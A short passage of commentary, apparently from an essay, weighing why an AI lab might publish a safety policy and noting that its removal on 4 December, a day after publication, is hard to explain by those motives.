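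None of these motives would make the policy worthless, because a lab can still follow a safety policy that it wrote to reassure investors or regulators. The promised model cards would let outsiders partly check whether it does. The policy's removal on 4 December is harder to explain by any of these motives, because a company that publishes a policy to impress somebody would normally leave it up for longer than a day.
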